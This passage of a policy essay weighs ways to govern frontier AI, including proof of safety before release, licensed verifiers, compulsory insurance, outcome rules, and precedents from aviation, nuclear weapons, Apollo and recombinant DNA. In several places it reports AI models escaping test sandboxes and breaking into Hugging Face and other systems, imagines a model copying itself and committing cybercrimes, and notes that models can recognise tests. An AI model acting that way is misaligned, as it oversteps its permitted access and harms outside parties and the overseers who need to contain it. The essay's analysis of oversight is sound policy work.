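A company may also want rules for self-interested reasons. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because an established company can afford evaluators and paperwork that would bankrupt a new one. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. These are good reasons to keep Anthropic from drafting the law but weaker reasons to reject the law, since a rule can benefit everyone else as well as the company that asks for it.

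Altman backed the essay and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, the Los Angeles Times reports. He was right that it did not need to wait. No law required OpenAI to pause part of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, after the July break-in, but it did so, according to Holland & Knight.

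This is a good answer to any developer that uses the lack of a law as an excuse. It is a less persuasive reason to do without a law, and Altman did not offer it as one. He wrote that safety measures have "significant costs" and that progress should be slower than it could be. The more expensive safety becomes, the less anyone can count on companies to pay for it voluntarily.

### Who may choose the risk

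On one view, a developer should not decide alone whether to go ahead with its next model, even if it knew exactly how likely the model was to cause a disaster and sincerely wanted what was best for everybody. A surgeon usually knows the odds of an operation much better than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. Eight billion people cannot each consent to an AI model, so the nearest practical substitute is a decision by people whom the public can vote out, under rules the public can see.

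Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, used this argument against Amodei's plan. If AI is as important as its makers believe, he wrote, "a small group of commercially aligned companies" cannot write its rules behind an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere would probably not be in the group. Persuasion's *the case for ai regulation* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the range of harms, from lost jobs to chatbots' part in suicides, is far too broad for one company or a hand-picked consortium to settle.

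The case for binding rules applies even when a company's choice looks good. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Gantt (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that these limits existed only as terms in a private contract. The public had no vote on them and would have none if the company dropped them or the government bought from a less scrupulous supplier. Anyone who approves of the limits therefore has a reason to want them in a statute.

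Officials who improvise do not have a much stronger claim to make these decisions than developers do. When the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model, it had no specific legal authority to block a release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticizes this. It agrees that private companies should not decide by themselves how to deploy such capabilities, but considers informal intervention a poor replacement. The legitimacy argument therefore supports legislation, but gives little support to an agency or a president acting on a hunch.

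It also leaves open which legislature should act and what it should choose. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A majority could legitimately choose that as well.

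AI risks cross borders, but a national law is answerable only to that country's voters. An American statute would give somebody in Lagos or Jakarta no more say than Anthropic does. Supporters of such a statute can reply that a legislature answerable to 340 million people is still better than a board answerable to shareholders. That seems right, but the statute would still fall well short of having everyone's consent.

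### Proof before release

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed that legislatures require developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. This would reverse the current burden of proof, under which a regulator who wants to stop a model generally has to find something wrong with it.

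In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, he said that AI systems should be banned outright from copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons, and that the government should be able to force systems that do such things off the market. These limits have the advantage that almost nobody would defend crossing them.

Russell has suggested a numerical limit on the risk of human extinction. He puts the tolerable chance of a nuclear meltdown at about one in a million per year. Extinction would be incomparably worse, so he suggests a limit of around one in 100 million per year. With eight billion people alive, that would still mean 80 expected deaths a year, so the limit is strict but hardly absurd.

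Developers' own estimates of the risk are far above Russell's limit. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. That figure was not annual and included outcomes other than extinction. If the 25% is spread over ten years and only a tenth of the bad outcomes are extinction, the annual extinction risk would be 0.25%, which is 250,000 times Russell's limit.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to prove that a system meets such a limit. Ordinary testing can't do it. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million failure-free trials. Each trial would have to represent a year of real use, because the limit is annual. The system would also have to behave the same way in the trials as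 it does in real use.

Russell answers that being unable to show a model is safe is the very problem at issue and does not excuse developers from the rule. If a restaurant cannot tell whether its wild mushrooms are poisonous, it should take them off the menu, and nobody would accept the difficulty of identifying them as a reason to serve them. This rebuts the claim that a duty to show safety would be unreasonable in principle, because even when no one can yet show it, developers can always comply by not releasing the model.

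Proving that a system is safe doesn't have to take millions of trials. Engineers can often show that a bridge is safe from the strength of its parts and the load it will carry. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes something similar for AI. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system could cause them. This may work for an AI that controls a power grid. It is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has a good mathematical model of everything its users might do with the answers. Developers of weaker models have an easier option, which is to show that the models lack the ability to do serious harm.

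Taken literally, then, Russell's threshold would allow weak models and block the most capable ones until the science improves, and nobody knows how long that would take. This amounts to a pause, which has drawbacks. Amodei, who considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will soon cure diseases, and that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, could reasonably conclude that a pause would do more harm than good. But that person is disputing the size of the risk, and Russell's rule would require the developer to provide evidence that the risk is small.

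A regulator might also back down and accept a number that nobody can check. Mowshowitz worries about this with the much milder risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory, since a company could probably game one if it wanted to. A legislature could start with failures that are easier to observe, such as sandbox escapes, and set stricter limits as the measurements improve.

There is also good reason to require some of the evidence before a developer trains a model or uses it internally, as Amodei now proposes. About 95% of the agents in OpenAI's runaway test were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model when it broke into Hugging Face.

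## Positions that divide the work between developers, private checkers and the state

Binding rules need people to enforce them, and the American government has few people who can test a frontier model. Supporters of dividing the work accept that shortage, at least for now. They would have the state license private organisations to do the checking, require developers to insure against the harm they might cause, or set a required result and penalise any developer that misses it. All of these arrangements leave most of the engineering to developers. The difficulty is finding people to judge that engineering who know enough and have a reason to be honest.

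### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea behind independent verification organisations in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, AI developers would have to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned that version into model legislation.

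Suppose a government decides that no model may give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Under Hadfield and Freedman's proposal, organisations that want to check this would apply for a licence, each submitting a plan to show that its methods are adequate and its staff independent. A developer would choose one of the licensed verifiers and give it access to the model, and the verifier would design and run the tests. If the model failed, the developer could retrain it, filter its answers or restrict who uses it, and then try again. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete.

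The government sets the acceptable risk here, but the statute determines whether a failed test stops a release. It does if developers may sell only certified models. If certification is voluntary, a developer can release the model anyway and lose only the benefits of a certificate.

Legislators have tried various benefits for developers that submit to verification. An Ohio bill would give them a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would assume they had been careful unless the victim showed otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers could charge verified developers less, and that government departments and large companies could buy only from them. Countries that lack the staff to test models could allow any model certified elsewhere in a trusted network.

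California's SB 813 offered developers much more: protection from tort claims, the civil lawsuits in which victims seek compensation, if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill, which Fathom backed, failed. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, had argued in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that developers would want this protection only if they feared the courts, so the scheme would work best while liability law stayed unpredictable, and clearer, fairer law would make certification less attractive. He also objected that the private bodies could not stop a reckless release, and that governments which relied on them would have less reason to build their own expertise.

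A liability shield may also leave people hurt by a certified model with nobody to sue, and it removes one of the developer's reasons to be more careful than the certificate requires.

Connecticut has gone further than any other state. Governor Ned Lamont signed its AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, and the law includes a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers. An official analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the April version of the scheme, which would run from July 2027 to June 2030. A verifier's certificate would count as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the kind of harm the verifier had checked. It would give no protection against the attorney general, and a developer could not use it after acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction the verifier required.

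These limits avoid most of the problems with California's shield, but the bill requires each aspiring verifier to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the metrics and targets that would show whether a model meets it. The state's consumer protection commissioner then decides whether to approve the applicant. The government therefore has only limited control over what counts as acceptable risk, since the definition comes from an applicant that may later depend on developers for its income.

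At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. An article in Fortune (2026) defends the bill by comparing AI with other industries, arguing that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a new plane is ready to fly, drug companies don't make the final judgment on their own trials, and public companies don't certify their own accounts. However, government agencies make the final decision on planes and drugs. Of the three examples, only company accounts are checked privately, by an auditor the company pays.

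### Developers hiring their own checkers

AI Frontiers objects to all of these bills because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition between verifiers is meant to improve the tests, and it may well make them faster and cheaper. But developers mainly want to pass, so verifiers with lenient tests would attract more business.

Lax verifiers would lose business to competitors if their mistakes soon came to light, but when disasters are rare, the mistakes probably wouldn't. Suppose a verifier approves ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%. In most years the lax verifier would therefore have the same disaster-free record as a strict one, and it would probably have more clients.

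Verifiers depend on developers for access as well as money. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic describes evaluators as developers' subordinates, who help with the companies' public relations and need permission to use their models. This is harsh, but an evaluator who has annoyed a developer may find it harder to test the next model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them especially vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess.

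The mildest remedy is to make the conflict of interest visible. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter standards would probably bring it business, but the standards are sensible. They would help readers of an assessor's report more than they would help an assessor who is afraid of losing a client.

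A stronger remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random would do this, and would leave evaluators little to gain from leniency. If every developer also paid into a common fund, no evaluator would depend on one company for its fees, which would remove most of the financial pressure. Evaluators would still need a legal right of access, because a developer could otherwise withhold information from a strict evaluator without dismissing it.

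The auditors that companies hire under the Accord will have the same conflict of interest with fewer safeguards. They need no government licence, which pleases Londono, but this means the government cannot revoke one for bad work. According to Desai, the Accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. It could also agree to leave the most dangerous risks out of its report. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

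Financial auditing can be useful even when the client pays for it. But accountants work to common standards, and they can lose their licences or face lawsuits from investors who relied on them. AI auditors have much less guidance, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes their field as young and still short of the infrastructure it needs. Promisingly, Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body has started to pair its security examinations with an AI certification that includes quarterly tests. Under the Accord, however, a developer can still choose an auditor that offers nothing similar.

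### Insurers as regulators

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurance depends on liability, since nobody buys cover for damages they will never have to pay. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from a legal think tank, favours liability because it grows with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to companies, which often know the cheapest ones.

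American law imposes less liability than its reputation suggests. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that the precaution would have helped. The AI industry is young and has few such precautions.

Insurance can also make people less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. A driver with full cover, for example, has less to lose from a crash. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this effect. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research and he spends many pages on insurers' failures.

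An insurer asked to sell a developer a $2 billion policy would want to inspect the company first, because it cannot set a sensible price without some idea of the risk. It would charge more for a larger operation and, if it could tell the difference, for weaker safeguards. It could also require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they refuse to cover a company whose employees log in with only a password. It could make the developer pay the first part of any loss, exclude some harms and reject claims after gross negligence. If the law required every frontier developer to carry insurance, an insurer could come close to stopping a model by withdrawing its cover.

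Some insurers have been fairly good at reducing the risks they cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect power stations, and their findings affect the premium. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

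An insurer may pay for safety that no customer would buy alone. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner doesn't benefit from the neighbours' added safety, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood does.

Other insurers have done harm. They pay for lawsuits, and a company can reduce its lawsuits without reducing the damage it does. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damning information after a breach. Trout considers this the worst way for the system to fail. He finds that insurers are more likely to reduce harm under these conditions:

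- **Clear and strict liability.** If a developer must pay whether or not it was careless, lawyers have less to argue about and prevention becomes the better investment.
- **A few large policies.** Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more of their attention.
- **A specialised insurer.** The best record belongs to mutuals, which are insurers owned by their own customers.
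- **Little competition between insurers.** Otherwise one insurer pays to make a customer safer and a rival then poaches the customer with a lower price.
- **Harm that appears quickly.** Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for premiums to change anybody's behaviour.
- **A danger that insurers have thought of.** They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them out.

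### What insurers cover now

Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, which suits insurers, but it meets few of the other conditions. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the harm so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Very few of those policies mention AI, and courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to add exclusions.

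AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, which cites the Financial Times. Another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that the technology was too much of a black box. Claims can be large even when nobody gets hurt. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel company, sued Google for $110 million over faulty search results that it blamed for $24 million in lost sales.

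Hardly anyone is insured against an AI catastrophe. Existing policies limit the payment for any one claim, and they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are some of the harms that worry people most about frontier models.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are retreating mainly because they cannot see which models their customers run, what the customers use them for or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never found a good way to verify their customers' security. An insurer would therefore need a competent verifier almost as much as a regulator would. The advantage of relying on insurers is that they would want the verifier to be strict, at least for losses up to the amount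 they have promised to pay.

### Why rich companies might still need insurance

The standard argument for compulsory insurance is that a company has too little reason to prevent harm if it is "judgment-proof", meaning it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout had made this argument about AI developers himself, and was surprised to find it weak for the biggest ones. He asked whether each could survive a bill of $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on figures from mid-2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily could, and xAI probably could because of Elon Musk's fortune. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere might well have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have pulled out instead.

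Anthropic was worth about $60 billion at the time. Its prospectus now describes a path to more than $2 trillion, so it could presumably come up with $20 billion. The finding is narrow, though, because $20 billion is a limit on what insurers can pay and is unrelated to how much damage an AI model could cause.

Trout thinks other pressures distort developers' decisions at least as much. Developers are racing for a market that their leaders believe will decide the future of humanity. Safety research costs money up front, and competitors can copy the results. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so the careless company would bear only part of the loss. Developers may also expect the government to rescue an industry it considers vital. Many founders are overconfident, and the one willing to build the most powerful system fastest is quite likely the one who most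 underestimates the danger.

Customers correct some of this by leaving a company whose chatbot makes things up, but they have much less reason to leave over harm to strangers. Trout imagined an accident of that sort, in which a model copied itself to other servers during testing and committed several major cybercrimes before anyone shut it down. Within a year, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face.

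His remedy is to require only a few frontier developers to insure against a short list of catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. A requirement for $100 million of general cover would apply to more companies but achieve less, since insurers could exclude the worst risks and wait to see what happened. He would also forbid developers to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. He expects that no ordinary insurer would volunteer to provide cover beyond about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if they refused.

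Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that a mutual could also arise if developers had to share the cost of each other's catastrophes. They would then have a reason to watch one another and might insure themselves jointly, as many of the largest American law firms do despite competing fiercely. Trout's history of nuclear power gives some reason to doubt this. American operators had to share the cost of major accidents from 1975, but they formed no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident, by which time they had also begun paying premiums in advance.

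Premiums may also be too small to change how developers behave. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Even if an exceptionally careful developer paid half as much as a careless one, it would save at most $100 million a year, which is very little for a company that hopes to be worth $2 trillion. Trout doubts that Musk or Sam Altman would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident, so a far smaller premium seems unlikely to sway them. Insurance would have to influence developers mainly through inspections, policy conditions and the threat of losing cover.

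In a mutual, the developers would own the insurer that set the conditions. Trout says it would become the central body for the industry's self-regulation. It should still be stricter than the Accord, because each member would share the others' losses. But all the members would want conditions that were cheap to meet, and none would lose more than its share of the cover, however bad the disaster.

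Trout (2024) proposed a government scheme for disasters too large for any private insurer to cover. It would charge developers a fee for each training run, so it would affect a model before release, which matters because much of the danger now arises inside the companies. He recommended basing the fee on effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used, adjusted for better algorithms. If the fee depended on effective compute alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, so the fee would discourage large models without rewarding safeguards.

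Under compulsory insurance, the developer finds the method, and the insurer checks it and may be able to stop a model by refusing cover. Nobody sets the acceptable risk directly. The legislature decides which harms a developer must pay for and how much cover it must carry, and the developer may then take any risk that somebody will insure. This is a reasonable way to deal with copyright claims, but it is less satisfying to anyone who thinks the public should decide whether to run a small risk of a pandemic, because compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for a say in the decision.

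### Rules that fix the result

An outcome rule sets a limit and leaves the method to the developer, much as American law limited pollution from cars without telling manufacturers how to build the engine. Like any binding rule, it also stops careless developers from undercutting responsible ones.

This works only if an outsider can measure the result early enough to act on it and the measurement is hard to fake. An inspector can test a car by collecting its exhaust and weighing the pollutants. Nobody has an instrument that measures the chance of a model helping someone start a pandemic, and by the time the result is obvious, a fine would come too late to prevent the harm.

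Some parts of AI safety are easier to measure. A regulator can ask whether a model escaped its test environment, whether anybody stole the weights, or how long a developer took to report a break-in. A legislature could require fewer than one escape in 1,000 tests. About 3,000 independent tests without an escape would be enough to show that a model meets this limit. A computer can run that many, unlike the number needed to check Russell's limit. The tests would still have to resemble real use, which is hard to guarantee when models can recognise a test.

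A rule like this could also punish the wrong company. Suppose one developer monitors its models closely and reports five escapes, while another barely checks and reports none. A fine for each escape would fall entirely on the first developer and give it a reason to monitor less. This worry is realistic, because Anthropic discovered its models' three break-ins only when it reviewed its past records. The state would have to require developers to keep proper logs and let an outsider read them, so it would still be prescribing part of the method and would still need a checker.

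For rarer dangers, a legislature could measure a proxy for the result. For example, it could require that a model withstand 200 hours of attempts by a team of skilled attackers to extract instructions for a biological weapon. An outsider could run that test before release. Passing would not show that the model was safe, since real attackers have more time and might succeed. A developer could also train a model to resist the known attacks and little else, so the testers would have to keep inventing new ones. But the rule would be much easier to enforce than a promise of "robust" controls.

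Connecticut's pilot may show whether anyone can write good rules of this kind. Applicants must propose measurable targets for each risk they want to check, and the bill called for an evaluation to reach legislators by 31 January 2029. Eighteen months should be long enough to find out whether the verifiers can agree on what to measure, though it is too short to learn whether they prevent rare disasters. Legislators could put any targets that hold up directly into a statute.

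## What past large undertakings show

Car exhaust limits are a convenient precedent for people who want binding rules on AI, while people who would rather leave safety to engineers usually cite aircraft.

### The argument from aircraft

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In June 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, according to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*. He said that nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and that it later became extremely reliable. Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on one in January 1930, but this hardly affects the argument because no engine ran until 1937. In a TIME interview that same year, *Yann LeCun*, he added that anyone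 can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but that designing one that doesn't takes expertise and took decades of fine-tuning.

LeCun soon applied the comparison to law, arguing in October 2023 that regulating AI at that point would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* (2023). He moved the date to 1925 when he repeated the comparison in a May 2024 post, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces.

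Mark Zuckerberg made a simpler version of the argument in a February 2016 interview with the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. He said that people built planes first and took care of flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built a plane if they had put safety first. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that in the same interview he also expected machines to keep serving people "unless we really mess something up".

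Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Engineers made past dangerous technologies safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults.
2. People who worried before a technology existed could contribute little, because they did not know what it would look like.
3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. Therefore engineers will make AI safe as they build it, and rules written in advance will mostly get in the way.

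Even if all of this is right, it covers when safety work happens and what sort of people do it, but not who decides how safe is safe enough. LeCun has described the usual sequence as a prototype, a small trial, a limited release, repairs, a wider release and then government safety standards. Chatbots went through the first five stages some time ago, so by his own account the standards are due. He could answer that he means future human-level systems, since he considers today's language models a dead end, but then his argument doesn't cover the models companies sell now.

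LeCun has not changed his mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was equally unconcerned about the summer's break-ins. He said the break-ins were totally preventable, blamed them on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of computer security. He is probably right about the sandboxes, but this is a poor reason to be unconcerned, because if the break-in at Hugging Face was totally preventable, one of the richest developers in the world failed to prevent it.

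Zuckerberg has moved further. His July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, accepted that AI more capable than people would raise "novel safety concerns". In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he called government policy necessary and said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. He controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace those directors, but this is still far from building planes first and making them safe later. He still argues from history that every transformative advance caused fear and left more people better off. He also opposes any policy that would slow American releases, even by a month. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, replied that AI models, including Meta's own, had already hacked other companies, Fortune (2026) reports. He asked what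 made Meta think that anyone could control something exponentially more capable.

### Mistakes that nobody can repair

Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can correct them. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators study the wreckage to make later planes safer. If a single crash could kill everyone, engineers would have to make the very first plane safe.

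This has been the standard reply to LeCun for a decade. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version, which compares AI to the genie in the lamp, who gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. He argues that a highly capable system connected to the internet could have an "irreversible impact on humanity" in this way without any malice. A mistake can also be irreversible without killing anyone, as when a thief steals a model's weights and the developer can't get them back.

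Even the mistakes that could be repaired did serious harm. TIME's editors noted in LeCun's interview that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, accepts in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that commercial flying is now extraordinarily safe, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, and he does not think AI developers have that long.

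LeCun argues that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. He expects AI developers to be equally sensible. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, adds that outside medicine, the risks of new technologies usually become clear quickly. Cars, railways and planes killed people as soon as they came into use. If AI is similar, small disasters will come well before a large one, leaving time to react.

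Hanania also compares the recent incidents to crash-testing a car after taking out the seatbelts and airbags. The comparison is partly fair, since OpenAI had turned off its models' usual restrictions for the hacking test. But a crash test is normally contained, while the hacking test affected outsiders.

The reply about irreparable mistakes therefore holds only if a disaster arrives with no smaller ones before it, or if smaller ones come first and nobody with the power to act does so. There is little historical evidence about the first possibility, but there are many examples of the second.

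### Aviation

Before 1926, Americans needed no federal licence to fly a plane or carry paying passengers. Much of the flying was in cheap army-surplus aircraft, and crashes frightened away customers, investors and insurers. More than 30 airmail pilots died in the service's first nine years. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's history, the industry urged Congress to regulate it because its leaders thought planes would never reach their commercial potential otherwise. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Zuckerberg is right that planes came first, 23 years before the Act, but the companies did not believe they could make flying safe by themselves.

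LeCun's example of jets only partly supports his argument. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean with 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying Comets, engineers modified them without knowing the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another broke up, killing 21.

The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate. At a state laboratory in Farnborough, scientists put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland had also tested for fatigue, but it had first put its test section under extra pressure, which toughened the metal and made the results look too good. Engineers did make the jet safe by refining it, as LeCun says, but they had help from a government laboratory and did it while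 a government kept the plane grounded.

### The Manhattan Project

The physicists who built the atomic bomb worried beforehand that it might burn up the atmosphere, a disaster nobody could repair. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the fireball would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test, and still recommended more work on it.

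This is a counterexample to the second step of LeCun's argument, because theory answered a safety question about a machine that did not exist yet. It also shows that very few people may choose a risk for everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the odds of destroying the earth had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe maintained that there had never been any real chance of destroying it.

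Later calculations were less reliable. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had to both promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained for years that it went easy on an industry it was trying to create, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. So government agencies, like private companies, can struggle to judge the safety of something they badly want to build.

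### Apollo

President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in 1961, Congress paid for it, and NASA and its contractors worked out how to do it. On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and almost anything burns fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it.

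The danger was not hard to foresee. The crew had complained months earlier about the amount of flammable material in the cabin. But NASA had used pure oxygen throughout its two previous programmes, Mercury and Gemini, without a fire in flight, and had come to think of it as safe.

NASA appointed the board of inquiry and supplied most of its members, but the board's report was severe. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968. Congress held hearings and set up a permanent safety panel, which could advise NASA but not stop a launch.

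Apollo is a fairly good precedent for letting builders fix their own mistakes. But NASA had no shareholders, and its managers personally knew the astronauts who had died. NASA's caution also didn't last. In January 1986, managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a freezing morning, although a contractor's engineers had advised against it the night before, and seven people died.

### Recombinant DNA

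In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. Paul Berg had already put off an experiment of this kind. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest work, and as far as anyone knows, every scientist complied.

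The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume research under precautions that increased with the estimated danger. One precaution required a new invention, bacteria so weakened that they could not live outside a laboratory.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the scientists' promise into guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow or risk losing their funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most followed them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of ordinary residents looked into them.

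No epidemic followed, and from 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. This is the most encouraging of the six cases for self-regulation, because the experts stopped before anybody got hurt. But they gave up fairly little. Biologists who paused in 1974 lost some months and perhaps the credit for a discovery, and hardly any had a company to worry about. The scientists also chose what to discuss at Asilomar and left out biological weapons.

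### Car emissions

By the early 1950s, research in California had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. The car makers responded with a joint research programme and an agreement to share their patents on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used this cooperation to keep any of them from fitting the controls early. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. The case is probably relevant to proposals for AI companies to coordinate on safety, because companies can also use such an agreement to delay safety measures.

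In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No mass-market car could meet these limits, and the manufacturers said they could not meet the deadline. Congress let them choose the method but set fines of up to $10,000 for every car that broke the limits.

By the 1975 model year, most new American cars had a catalytic converter, which suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard had helped develop. Honda met the 1975 emissions limits without a converter by redesigning its engine. A law requiring converters would have ruled out that solution.

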